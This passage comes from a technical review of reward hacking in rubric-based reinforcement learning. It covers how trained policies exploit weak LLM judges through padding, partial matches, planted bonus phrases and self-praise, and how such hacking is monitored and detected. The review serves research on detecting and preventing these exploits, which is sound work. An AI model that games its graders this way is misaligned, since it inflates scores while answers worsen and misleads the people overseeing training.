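5. Write down before the run what result will stop it and which checkpoint to keep.

The second step detects a training judge that misapplies the rubric, and the third detects a rubric that leaves something out. The human comparison is meant to catch mistakes that all the models make.

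In the second step, the designer should look for a widening gap between the two judges' scores. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which uses a similar double grading, points out that a fixed bias only shifts a judge's curve by a constant. But a bias can also grow during training. A judge that favours long answers inflates its scores more as the answers get longer, and if both judges favour them, the two curves rise together and no gap appears.

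### Mahmoud and colleagues' test of weak and strong judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI applied most of this procedure in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and the other used GPT-OSS-120B. Gunjal and colleagues, also at Scale AI, used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Every 25 steps, a panel of three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers to 300 held-out prompts.

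Their main measure, the exploitation rate, is the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge credits it now but didn't at the previous checkpoint. Suppose the chest-pain answer changes as follows between two checkpoints.

| Criterion (weight) | Training judge before | Training judge now | Reference judges rejecting it | New credit | Counted as wrong |
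|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urges urgent care (5) | Not met | Met | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Says not to drive (3) | Not met | Met | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Names the warning signs (2) | Not met | Met | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Uses plain words (2) | Met | Met | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The new credits total 10 and the wrong ones total 3, so the exploitation rate is 30%. The measure is conservative because a single dissenting reference judge keeps a doubtful credit out of the count.

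| Run | Training judge's agreement with the panel | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medical, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Larger policies had the same problem. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, the rate for policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

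A rise in the rate of new wrong credits is more informative than its level, because a judge that flips at random on borderline answers will produce some wrong credits even when the policy has learned nothing. The rate can also rise because real improvements run out, so designers need to read it alongside the panel's own score. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, that score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. Even the weak judge had produced a policy that the panel rated well above the starting model, and the harm came from training for too long.

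HealthBench shows the same pattern. GPT-4.1 graded each medical checkpoint's answers to 1,000 of its conversations.

| Step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and then fell by 0.015. The paper reports this as a loss of 25% of the gain, but its scores give 19%. A drop this small in a single run could be partly noise, though the panel's score also declined late in that run.

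### How the judges were fooled

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. GPT-5.4 described why the training judge had made each mistake, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups:

- *Partial credit for a compound criterion* (36.0%). The criterion asks for advice to call an ambulance and not to drive, and the judge accepts an answer that mentions only the ambulance.
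- *Implied content treated as stated* (34.6%). The criterion asks why the symptoms are urgent, and the judge infers the reason from "call an ambulance now".
- *Loose matching* (29.4%). The criterion asks for pain spreading to the arm, and the judge accepts a general remark about warning signs.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. A stronger judge therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistake less often. Splitting compound criteria before training should remove many cases in the first group, although the researchers didn't test this. Grading one criterion per call is less promising, because it changed agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 points.

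### The self-internalization gap

Using three frontier judges to check every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap, which compares the policy's answers with and without access to the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in its instructions. The same policy then calculates how probable those answers would be with and without the rubric. For an answer *o* to prompt *x* with rubric *C*, the gap is the average over all tokens of

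$$\ln \pi(o \mid x) - \ln \pi(o \mid x, C)$$

Suppose the policy gives each token of such an answer a probability of 0.8 with the rubric and 0.6 without it. The gap in log-probability is ln 0.6 − ln 0.8, or −0.29. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.7, the gap shrinks to −0.13. The policy is now more likely to write without the rubric what it would have written with it.

In all four runs, the gap tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's best score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so someone relying on it would have had no reason to stop training much earlier.

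The measure is useful only if the answers written with the rubric don't get worse during training, and they didn't. In the two weak-judge runs, where a decline was most likely, the panel's scores for these answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. The untrained model already scored 0.75 on the medical prompts when it could read the rubric, twice the highest score that training achieved without it. Growing length can't explain the pattern either, because answers grew most in the weak-judge runs, where the gap stopped closing.

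The gap is measured against an answer written to satisfy the rubric, so it can't be used to detect faults in the rubric. A policy that had perfectly learned a bad rubric would have a gap of zero.

### When the rubric leaves faults unstated

The medical run with GPT-OSS-120B showed signs of success: the judge was accurate, exploitation was stable and HealthBench improved. The three reference judges then compared the final policy with the starting model on 500 prompts. With the rubric, they preferred the final policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without it, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%.

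| Quality, rated 1 to 7 without the rubric | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This may be because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature. Criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

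Among answers to the same prompt, those that satisfied more of the inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims. The *proportion* of false claims was unrelated to how many criteria an answer satisfied, so the extra errors seem to come mainly from making more claims. For example, an answer to the patient with chest pain might begin with advice to call an ambulance, then list fifteen conditions and describe two of them wrongly.

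This is strong evidence that the rubrics and the rubric-free judges applied different standards, but weaker evidence that the answers got worse for readers. Nobody asked doctors or patients which answers they preferred, and the rubric-free judges had their own instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to mark a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. They also rated conciseness before giving an overall mark.

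Still, overall quality fell in all four runs. Using the stronger training judge roughly halved the fall in medicine and cut it by more than half in science, but even the best trained policy won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons.

HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are better balanced, with 22.5% of their weight on avoiding faults. On its questions, the policy's rubric-free overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41, but it fell while the policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.31. A higher score on a rubric-based benchmark can therefore hide a drop in quality, just as a higher training reward can.

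### Planting a known bias in the judge

In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly which of the judge's preferences the policy has learned to exploit, or when. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built known preferences into the reward. One judge graded each answer against the rubric, giving a "clean" score. A second judge checked for one irrelevant feature and added 0.5 to the reward if it was present. They trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on the total.

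The four planted features were a favoured word or phrase, a warm closing, a fixed format, and praise of the answer itself. The researchers tried each on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. They dated the start of hacking to the step where the total had diverged from the clean score and the feature had also become common among top-scoring answers.

| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio early in training | Hacking began at step | Detection agent's estimate |
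|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| HealthBench | Favoured phrase | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| VerInstruct | Favoured word | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

Two of the eight runs showed no hacking: the one with a bonus for warm closings on VerInstruct and the one with a bonus for the fixed format on HealthBench. A bonus can't affect training if no rollout receives it, and the researchers suggest that these features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover.

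An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones during the first 60 steps. Features with low ratios took much longer to spread, probably because training was discouraging the answers that contained them. Reducing the bonus delayed hacking but didn't prevent it. For the favoured phrase on HealthBench, hacking began at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0 and at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3. A run may look healthy at step 300 only because the model hasn't yet begun to exploit the judge's weakness.

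Some hacks do much more damage than others. Training on the clean score alone raised the HealthBench result from 42.8 to 47.4. The result was only 44.4 with the favoured phrase and 36.1 with self-praise, which is well below the untrained model. On VerInstruct, the self-praising policy also got worse at following instructions, yet its ArenaHard score was 10.5, compared with 10.3 before training, so a designer who checked only a general benchmark like ArenaHard would have missed the damage.

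### Detecting hacking from the training log

Wang and colleagues also built a detection agent, a language model with tools for searching the log and running calculations. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate clean score. It compares early and late answers, picks a suspicious feature, counts how often the feature appears at different steps, and then searches more closely around the rise.

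The agent's estimates of when hacking began were off by an average of 20 steps, and each run cost about five cents. A simpler monitor that judged sampled steps one at a time missed three of the six cases. Comparing answers over time matters because a single answer ending in "feel free to ask" looks normal. The comparison also has to include the middle of the run. In one exploratory trial, a detector that looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints dated the hacking to step 631 instead of 116. People can use the same method without an agent by counting a suspected phrase at about ten checkpoints and reading answers from around the point where the count rises sharply.

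All six test runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without it. The planted features were also easy to see in the text. A gradual loss of accuracy or relevance, like the one in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, would presumably be much harder to spot.

### Extreme scores as an early warning

In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) found a warning sign in the rewards. In their method, a model searches for evidence about a question, turns the evidence into a rubric, and trains on answers graded with that rubric. The trained model writes the rubrics for the next round, so any distortion in one round can carry over into the next.

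Researchers deliberately trained a 30-billion-parameter model for too many rounds and tracked *polarization*, the share of answers that scored either 0 or at least 0.99.

| Round | Average training reward | Polarization | Average on three research benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.096 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.054 | 51.3 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.195 | 51.1 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.249 | 22.7 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.767 | Training collapsed |

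The reward peaked in round 4, when the model was writing fluent answers that had little to do with the questions. In round 5, all four rollouts for a prompt became nearly identical, so learning stopped.

Their rule is to stop after round *n* if polarization *P* exceeds the larger of 0.15 and twice its previous value:

$$P_n > \max(0.15,\ 2P_{n-1})$$

In round 3, the threshold was 0.15, because twice 0.054 is only 0.108. Polarization was above it, at 0.195, so the rule would have stopped training one round before the collapse. KL divergence gave no such warning. Its end-of-round value fell every round, from 0.310 in the first to 0.066 in the fourth, because it was measured from the previous round's model.

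Mei and colleagues applied the rule only in retrospect. Their figures don't support their claim that it also stops a 14-billion-parameter model at the right round, because polarization in that model rose 2.4-fold, from 0.026 to about 0.06, far below the threshold of 0.15. The threshold also needs to be reconsidered for other rubrics, since many honest answers would score 1 on a rubric of three easy criteria. A sudden jump in extreme scores is a good reason to read some answers, and the designer can set the threshold from a pilot run.

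### Do reference judges share the training judge's mistakes?

Most of this evidence comes from language models checking other language models. If they all make the same mistakes, a reference judge may overrate the same answers as the training judge.

The overlap is large among leading models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers where the better one was known. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The effective number of independent judges among *n* judges with average error correlation ρ is

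$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

which gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same thing on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labeled by 100 people. Nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions. Stronger models can also be biased. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges tested, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

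However, the procedure needs a reference judge whose errors differ from the *training* judge's, and that is easier to find. Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. A leading model should therefore catch most of a small training judge's mistakes, though probably fewer when the training judge is also strong. A second and third leading model add much less than the first, so the money may be better spent on human checks.

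Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts, using about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. They used macro-F1, which averages performance on passes and fails.

| Judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Reference judges, range | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |

The experts' verdicts support the finding that GPT-4o-mini was the worse judge. But GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts as well as the panel did, so some of the 15% to 21% of its new credits that the panel rejected may have been correct. The experts graded answers by older GPT-4 models, so nobody has checked how well any of these judges handle answers from a policy that has learned to exploit one of them.

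### What human checks add

Human judges make different mistakes than language models do, and they can object to faults that no rubric or judging prompt mentions. A fairly small sample is enough to find a large problem. With 100 verdicts, each from a different person or on a different pair of answers, the margin of error on the win rate is about ten percentage points, so a true win rate of 30% would be easy to distinguish from 50%. Detecting a slight decline, such as to 47%, would take more than a thousand verdicts.

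Some of the sample should be pairs where the judges with and without the rubric disagree, because those show which of the two standards readers prefer. The rest should be random, since the judges won't disagree when every model makes the same mistake. For the medical assistant, the reviewers should be physicians. Physicians often disagree about borderline answers, as Borgohain and Mariathas found, so each pair needs more than one reviewer.

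Several verdicts on the same pair of answers don't count as independent results. Hossain and colleagues tested whether one set of answers was better than another, counting either each judge's vote or each pair as an independent observation. In up to 28% of cases, the difference was statistically significant only when they counted each vote. The same caution applies to human reviewers who share a specialty or a set of instructions.

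### Fixing the stopping rule in advance

A designer who looks at twenty checkpoints and several measures will always find one that looks good. Fixing the rule before training prevents this. For the medical assistant, it might have two parts:

- Check the reference judge's score every 50 steps. Stop after three checks in a row without a new best, and return to the best checkpoint.
- Compare that checkpoint with the starting model on fresh prompts, using physicians and a judge without the rubric. Release it only if it wins more than half the comparisons with both.

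The HealthBench scores from Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs show how the first part of the rule would work. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the best score came at step 200 and the next three were lower, so the rule would have stopped the run at step 350 and kept the checkpoint from step 200. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the best score came at step 350 and only two checks followed, so the run would have continued to its end.

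The second part is much harder to pass. The final checkpoints of all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' policies lost to the starting model when the judge couldn't see the rubric. An earlier checkpoint might have done better. If none did, stopping training sooner wouldn't be enough, and the designer would have to change the reward.

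## Changing the reward so that it is harder to exploit

If the checks show that the medical assistant's score is rising while its answers get worse, the best fix depends on which fault caused the decline. A run can have more than one fault.

| What the checks show | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reference judges reject criteria that the training judge credits | The judge credits too much | Demand evidence for each credit |
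| Judges agree on the rubric score, but readers prefer the old answers | The rubric omits a fault | Add criteria drawn from the policy's own answers |
| Every rollout gets full marks on many criteria | Those criteria no longer affect training | Replace them |
| Trusted scores peak and then fall while the rubric stays the same | The policy has learned a fixed target | Vary which criteria count at each step |

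### A judge that credits too much

Fan and Yoon (2026) tested how much a judge's verdict depends on the content the criterion requires in *MetaRubric*. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit in training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever satisfied the criterion, leaving the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before, and GPT-5.4-mini credited 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted the general remarks instead, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. Deleting the required content therefore lowered GPT-4o-mini's figure by only 11 percentage points more than deleting the general remarks did. Some of GPT-5.5's edits may have left traces of the required content, which would make the judges look worse than they are.

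To address this, Fan and Yoon have the judge give three scores from 0 to 1: whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether the evidence supports it. The answer's credit is the lowest of the three. For example, if a criterion requires the assistant to ask how long the pain has lasted and the answer only says that duration matters, the judge might give scores of 0.9, 0 and 0.8, and the answer would get no credit. Because the same judge gives all three scores, it can still make the same mistake in each. Fan and Yoon therefore add a second reward, in which a small separate model reads only the answer and tries to answer multiple-choice questions about the facts the answer should contain.

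The full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with an answer key, by 6.0 to 20.4 points over GRPO with a fixed judge. On HealthBench's hard questions, the gain was 2.5 to 3.2 points. The method also reweights and rewrites criteria during training, so the three scores may account for only part of these gains.

A program can do some of the grading in place of a judge model. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models at Huawei to answer questions about images. If a criterion has a definite answer, one model extracts the relevant value from the response and a fixed program compares it with the target. The extractor doesn't see the target, because it might copy the target instead of finding the value in the response. A judge model grades the other criteria as 0, 0.5 or 1 against a written reference. Neither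 the extractor nor the judge sees the image, because they might work out the answer from it, and a response could then get credit for an answer it doesn't contain.

In the chest-pain case, the extractor would output the answer's advice on when the patient should get help ("soon" or "now"), and the program would compare it with the required "now". The extractor has to output a value because, if it output "suitably urgent: yes", a model would still be making the judgment, and Yu and colleagues rule out such criteria.

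Hiding the target from an extractor is compatible with the evidence that judges do better with source material. A judge needs the reference because it makes the comparison itself, whereas the program makes the comparison when an extractor is used.

Yu and colleagues tested their grading model on ordinary responses and on 1,000 bad ones. The table shows how accurate the model was on the ordinary responses and how often it gave undeserved credit to three of the four kinds of bad response.

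| Setting | Ordinary responses | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Written to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Grader sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Nothing hidden | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No checking program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Hiding information hardly changes accuracy on ordinary responses, so a designer who tested only those would see no reason to do it. Even the full method gives credit to nearly one in five responses written to fool it.

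The reward is also zero if the response fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more of them. A 30-billion-parameter model averaged 73.5% over 15 benchmarks before training. Training it with this reward on three separate datasets raised the average to 77.7%, 78.1% and 78.2%, compared with 76.4%, 76.4% and 77.4% for rewarding correct final answers alone. Yu and colleagues chose the best of ten checkpoints using those same benchmarks, which inflates the scores for both methods. The baseline also had no rubric, so the comparison shows that adding a carefully graded rubric to an answer check helps, but it doesn't show how much better such a rubric is than an ordinary one.

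### A rubric that omits a fault

Accurate judging doesn't help if the rubric leaves out something that matters. The policies that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a strong judge still lost to the starting model when judges couldn't see the rubric. RubricArmor looks for such gaps before training, but some faults appear only after the policy starts to change.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) adds criteria to the rubric at every training step. For each prompt, the model o3-mini reads eight pairs of responses, each with one from the current policy and one from an earlier version. It lists differences that the human-written rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. A second pass removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.

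One of their examples is a question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the rubric gives nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility gets full marks, as does one that adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Comparing the two answers can reveal both the padding and the useful addition.

The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on general prompts for the first three columns of this table and on science and mathematics prompts for the last.

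| Training | AlpacaEval wins | Adjusted for length | Arena-Hard wins | GPQA-Diamond accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% | 34.7% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Plus criteria from single responses | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% | 33.6% |
| Plus criteria from pairs (initial model) | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% | 37.6% |
| Plus criteria from pairs (previous step's policy) | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% | 38.1% |

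Criteria drawn from pairs of responses did better than criteria drawn from single responses on every measure. The largest AlpacaEval gain over human-written rubrics was 8.6 points, but it fell to 2.4 after adjusting for length, so much of it probably came from longer answers. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, where answer length can't influence a judge, was about two points.

Grading research reports requires criteria that depend on facts the rubric writer may not know. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write such reports. GPT-4.1 writes the first criteria after a search on the question, and these apply throughout training. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads all the rollouts for a prompt, including what the model found, and adds criteria for new strengths or faults. GPT-4.1-mini grades the rollouts. The training program then deletes any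 added criterion on which all the rollouts scored the same. From the remaining added criteria, it keeps a limited number with the widest spread of scores.

The researchers demonstrated the idea by training on a single request for a survey paper, with a deliberately weak starting rubric. Some rollouts contained irrelevant Python code, which few people would think to forbid in advance. GPT-4.1 added criteria against it, and the code became less common.

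In full training, the added criteria raised the average score on three benchmarks by up to two points, and the advantage grew as training went on. Searching before writing the first criteria also helped. After 500 steps with fixed rubrics, the average over four benchmarks was 56.7 with search and 55.6 without.

The criteria didn't have to come from a stronger model. When Qwen3-8B, the model the policy started from, both wrote the criteria and acted as judge, the average score on four benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 58.3 in 1,000 steps, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models. But an 8-billion-parameter policy collapsed with the same judge in Plesner and colleagues' experiments, so a designer shouldn't count on this result.

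### Criteria that every rollout satisfies

As the policy improves, every rollout gets full marks on more of the criteria, and those criteria stop affecting the advantages. RARE, a method Tian and colleagues developed for video scripts, can replace a criterion only when all eight scripts for a request get full marks on it. GPT-5.4 compares the scripts and writes up to three new criteria with the same maximum scores, and the training judge grades the same eight scripts again before the policy is updated. RARE keeps criteria on which every script scores badly, because they may describe something the policy still has to learn.

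In one case, all eight scripts contained the elements the user had requested. The replacement criterion tested whether the script explained its events. A script that revealed its ghost to be a fear of failure scored zero because it left the supernatural events unexplained.

The researchers compared three kinds of replacement, averaging four runs of each.

| Rubric during training | Average script score |
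|---|---|
| Fixed for each request | 72.0 |
| Replacements reward strengths | 74.0 |
| Replacements of both kinds | 74.6 |
| Replacements penalize flaws | 75.8 |
| DR Tulu's method, adapted to scripts | 70.4 |

Penalizing flaws probably worked best because it spread the scripts' scores further apart. When GPT-5.4 wrote both kinds of criteria for the same eight scripts, scores on the flaw criteria had 19% more variance. GPT-5.4 also had access to the policy's actual mistakes, unlike the models that wrote Gunjal and colleagues' criteria for faults.

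GPT-5.4 also graded the final scripts, so the gain could partly reflect its own preferences. In 60 blind comparisons, a majority of three human raters preferred the flaw-penalizing policy's script 38 times and the fixed-rubric policy's 13 times, with no winner in the other nine. The raters were computer science students, not screenwriters. The method needed 7.8% more model calls than a fixed rubric.

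The low score for DR Tulu's method is weaker evidence because Tian and colleagues adapted the method to a task without web search, and web search had given it part of its original advantage. Still, the adapted method could discard added criteria that remained useful, which RARE avoids.

Another way to limit changes is to revise the rubric only when tied scores persist. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) pauses policy training when too many groups have nearly equal scores, improves the rubrics until the gains level off, and then resumes training.

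### A fixed target that the policy has learned

A criterion is easier to exploit if it counts at every training step. For example, if a tidy bulleted summary satisfies "well organized" on every prompt, training keeps reinforcing it. Motwani and colleagues' curriculum changes the reward over time by adding criteria one at a time. *Rubric Dropout*, a project led from Scale AI, instead leaves a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every step, always keeping at least three criteria. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra compute.

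The same criteria must be dropped for all the rollouts for a prompt. Suppose a rubric gives four points for advising an ambulance, three for warning the patient not to drive, two for using plain words and one for naming the warning signs. Answer R meets every criterion except plain words. Answer S is the same but also omits the warning signs, so it is never better than R.

| Criterion removed | R's score | S's score |
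|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Ambulance | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Not driving | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Plain words | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Warning signs | 0.78 | 0.78 |

With a shared selection, R scores at least as high as S. If the designer instead dropped a random criterion separately for each answer, R might score 0.67 without the ambulance criterion while S scored 0.88 without the plain-words criterion. S would score higher in 5 of the 16 possible combinations, and GRPO would then reinforce the worse answer. With a shared selection, dividing by the remaining points also makes no difference, because GRPO's normalization cancels the divisor.

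Dropout doesn't favour any answer on average, but it makes the reward noisier for answers that depend on one criterion. Suppose one answer beats its group's average by four points on a single criterion, and another beats it by one point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being removed, both answers keep an average lead of two points, but the standard deviation of that lead is two points for the first and one for the second. A trick that satisfies one criterion should therefore spread more slowly than a broad improvement. The paper offers this explanation as an intuition and doesn't claim to have established it.

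The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on HealthBench's hard questions or on ResearchQA, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers as a reference judge. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy's reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers rose to 72%. The table gives the average reference score over steps 400 to 600, with each run's best score in brackets.

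| Subject and model size | No dropout | About 30% removed | About 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8B | 28.2 (31.2) | 29.2 (30.9) | 30.1 (31.5) |
| Medical, 4B | 23.2 (27.9) | 23.9 (28.0) | 26.2 (28.8) |
| Medical, 1.7B | 16.3 (19.8) | 18.0 (20.1) | 16.3 (19.8) |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 (67.5) | 56.8 (69.4) | 57.4 (69.8) |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 (63.2) | 47.0 (62.6) | 43.7 (63.4) |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 (50.3) | 36.8 (53.6) | 37.8 (52.3) |

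Dropout also reduced the share of criteria that the training judge credited and the reference judge rejected, from 37.3% to 29.5% for the largest science policy and from 40.4% to 37.2% for the largest medical one. The improvements were mostly in substance. At step 600, the largest medical policy passed 44.0% of the criteria on taking the user's context into account with half the criteria removed, compared with 31.3% without dropout. Its pass rate on communication barely changed.

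The medical gains are small compared with the variation between runs. The researchers repeated only one of these settings, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half the criteria removed, and the second run averaged 23.1%, about the same as no dropout. The larger science gains are more convincing, although each comes from a single run.

### Dropout compared with stopping early

Dropout barely changed peak scores in most settings, so it helped mainly by reducing the decline afterwards. The decline was still large, with the largest science policy losing 16.4 points after its peak when half the criteria were removed, compared with 21.5 without dropout. In every row of the table, the best checkpoint without dropout scored higher than the late average with it. A designer who can find that checkpoint gets a higher score by stopping there than by adding dropout and training on.

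Finding the peak checkpoint requires a reference judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. Dropout is therefore most useful as a cheap safeguard when reference checks are infrequent or the peak is hard to see. In two runs that continued for two full passes through the data, dropout did more than delay the decline. At equal levels of undeserved credit, the medical policy with dropout scored 0.2 to 2.5 points higher than the one without. A length control might also have prevented some of the damage, since late in training every science answer from the largest policy without dropout hit the length limit.

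### Block dropout and reweighting

Removing criteria independently at random works poorly when they overlap. If a rubric contains "recommends urgent care", "conveys urgency" and "tells the patient not to wait", removing each with 50% probability removes all three only one time in eight. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes the whole group together, so the urgency requirement disappears half the time. In a sample of science answers, removing half the criteria independently eliminated only about 20% of the variation in reward, compared with an estimated 30% for block dropout.

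Block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across the six combinations of subject and model size. The largest gain was again for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, which had two runs of each method. That gain is from the later pair of runs, and in the earlier pair block dropout scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary dropout.

A designer could also do the opposite and concentrate the reward on the most informative criteria. POW3R, a reweighting method, gives more weight to criteria on which the rollouts in a group differ. *Rubric Dropout* tested a simplified version of POW3R, without its smoothing over time or its balancing between categories of criteria. This version had a late average of 27.0% on the medical test, below the 28.2% for the unchanged rubric, although their peaks were almost the same. The researchers suggest that the criteria on which rollouts differ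 are often the ones the policy is learning to exploit.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found that POW3R scored about 0.9 points higher than ordinary GRPO on average. That score measured how well policies satisfied the criteria. Both results may be right, because reweighting can raise rubric scores without protecting the policy against late exploitation. The paper's own method, which predicts each criterion's difficulty from its wording, gained another 0.8 points and produced shorter answers than ordinary GRPO.

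### The costs of a moving reward

When the rubric changes during training, rewards from before and after the change are not directly comparable. In RARE's flaw-penalizing runs, scripts that had full marks on the old criteria averaged 0.82 on the replacements. Replacing three of six equally weighted criteria would therefore lower the reward by 0.09 for identical scripts. Two runs with different rubric histories are even harder to compare. The designer should save the current rubric with every checkpoint and evaluate with a fixed rubric and fixed test prompts. Dropout makes this evaluation easier because the judge has already graded the full rubric.

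New criteria can also be wrong, and the checks on them are often weak. Rezaei and colleagues remove duplicates, and RARE checks the format and has the judge grade the answers again, but none of these checks tests whether answers that meet a criterion are better. Selecting for widely spread scores, as DR Tulu does, can even favour bad criteria. If a judge couldn't apply a criterion and guessed yes or no at random, the standard deviation of the scores would be about 0.5, the largest possible, so that criterion might outrank a sound one.

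Fan and Yoon use a stricter test, accepting a revision only if it brings the judge's verdicts closer to trusted verdicts on separate cases and preserves the criterion's original meaning. The method requires trusted verdicts, and it can't extend the rubric to cover a fault it omitted, because revisions may only clarify existing requirements.

The policy may also stop meeting a criterion once it has been replaced. When Tian and colleagues sampled new scripts at the end of training, 90.4% still got full marks on the criteria that RARE had replaced. Part of the shortfall probably predates the replacement, since eight perfect scripts don't prove that the policy always meets a criterion. A failure rate of about one in ten may be acceptable for video scripts, but a medical assistant that omitted the advice to call an ambulance that often would be dangerous.

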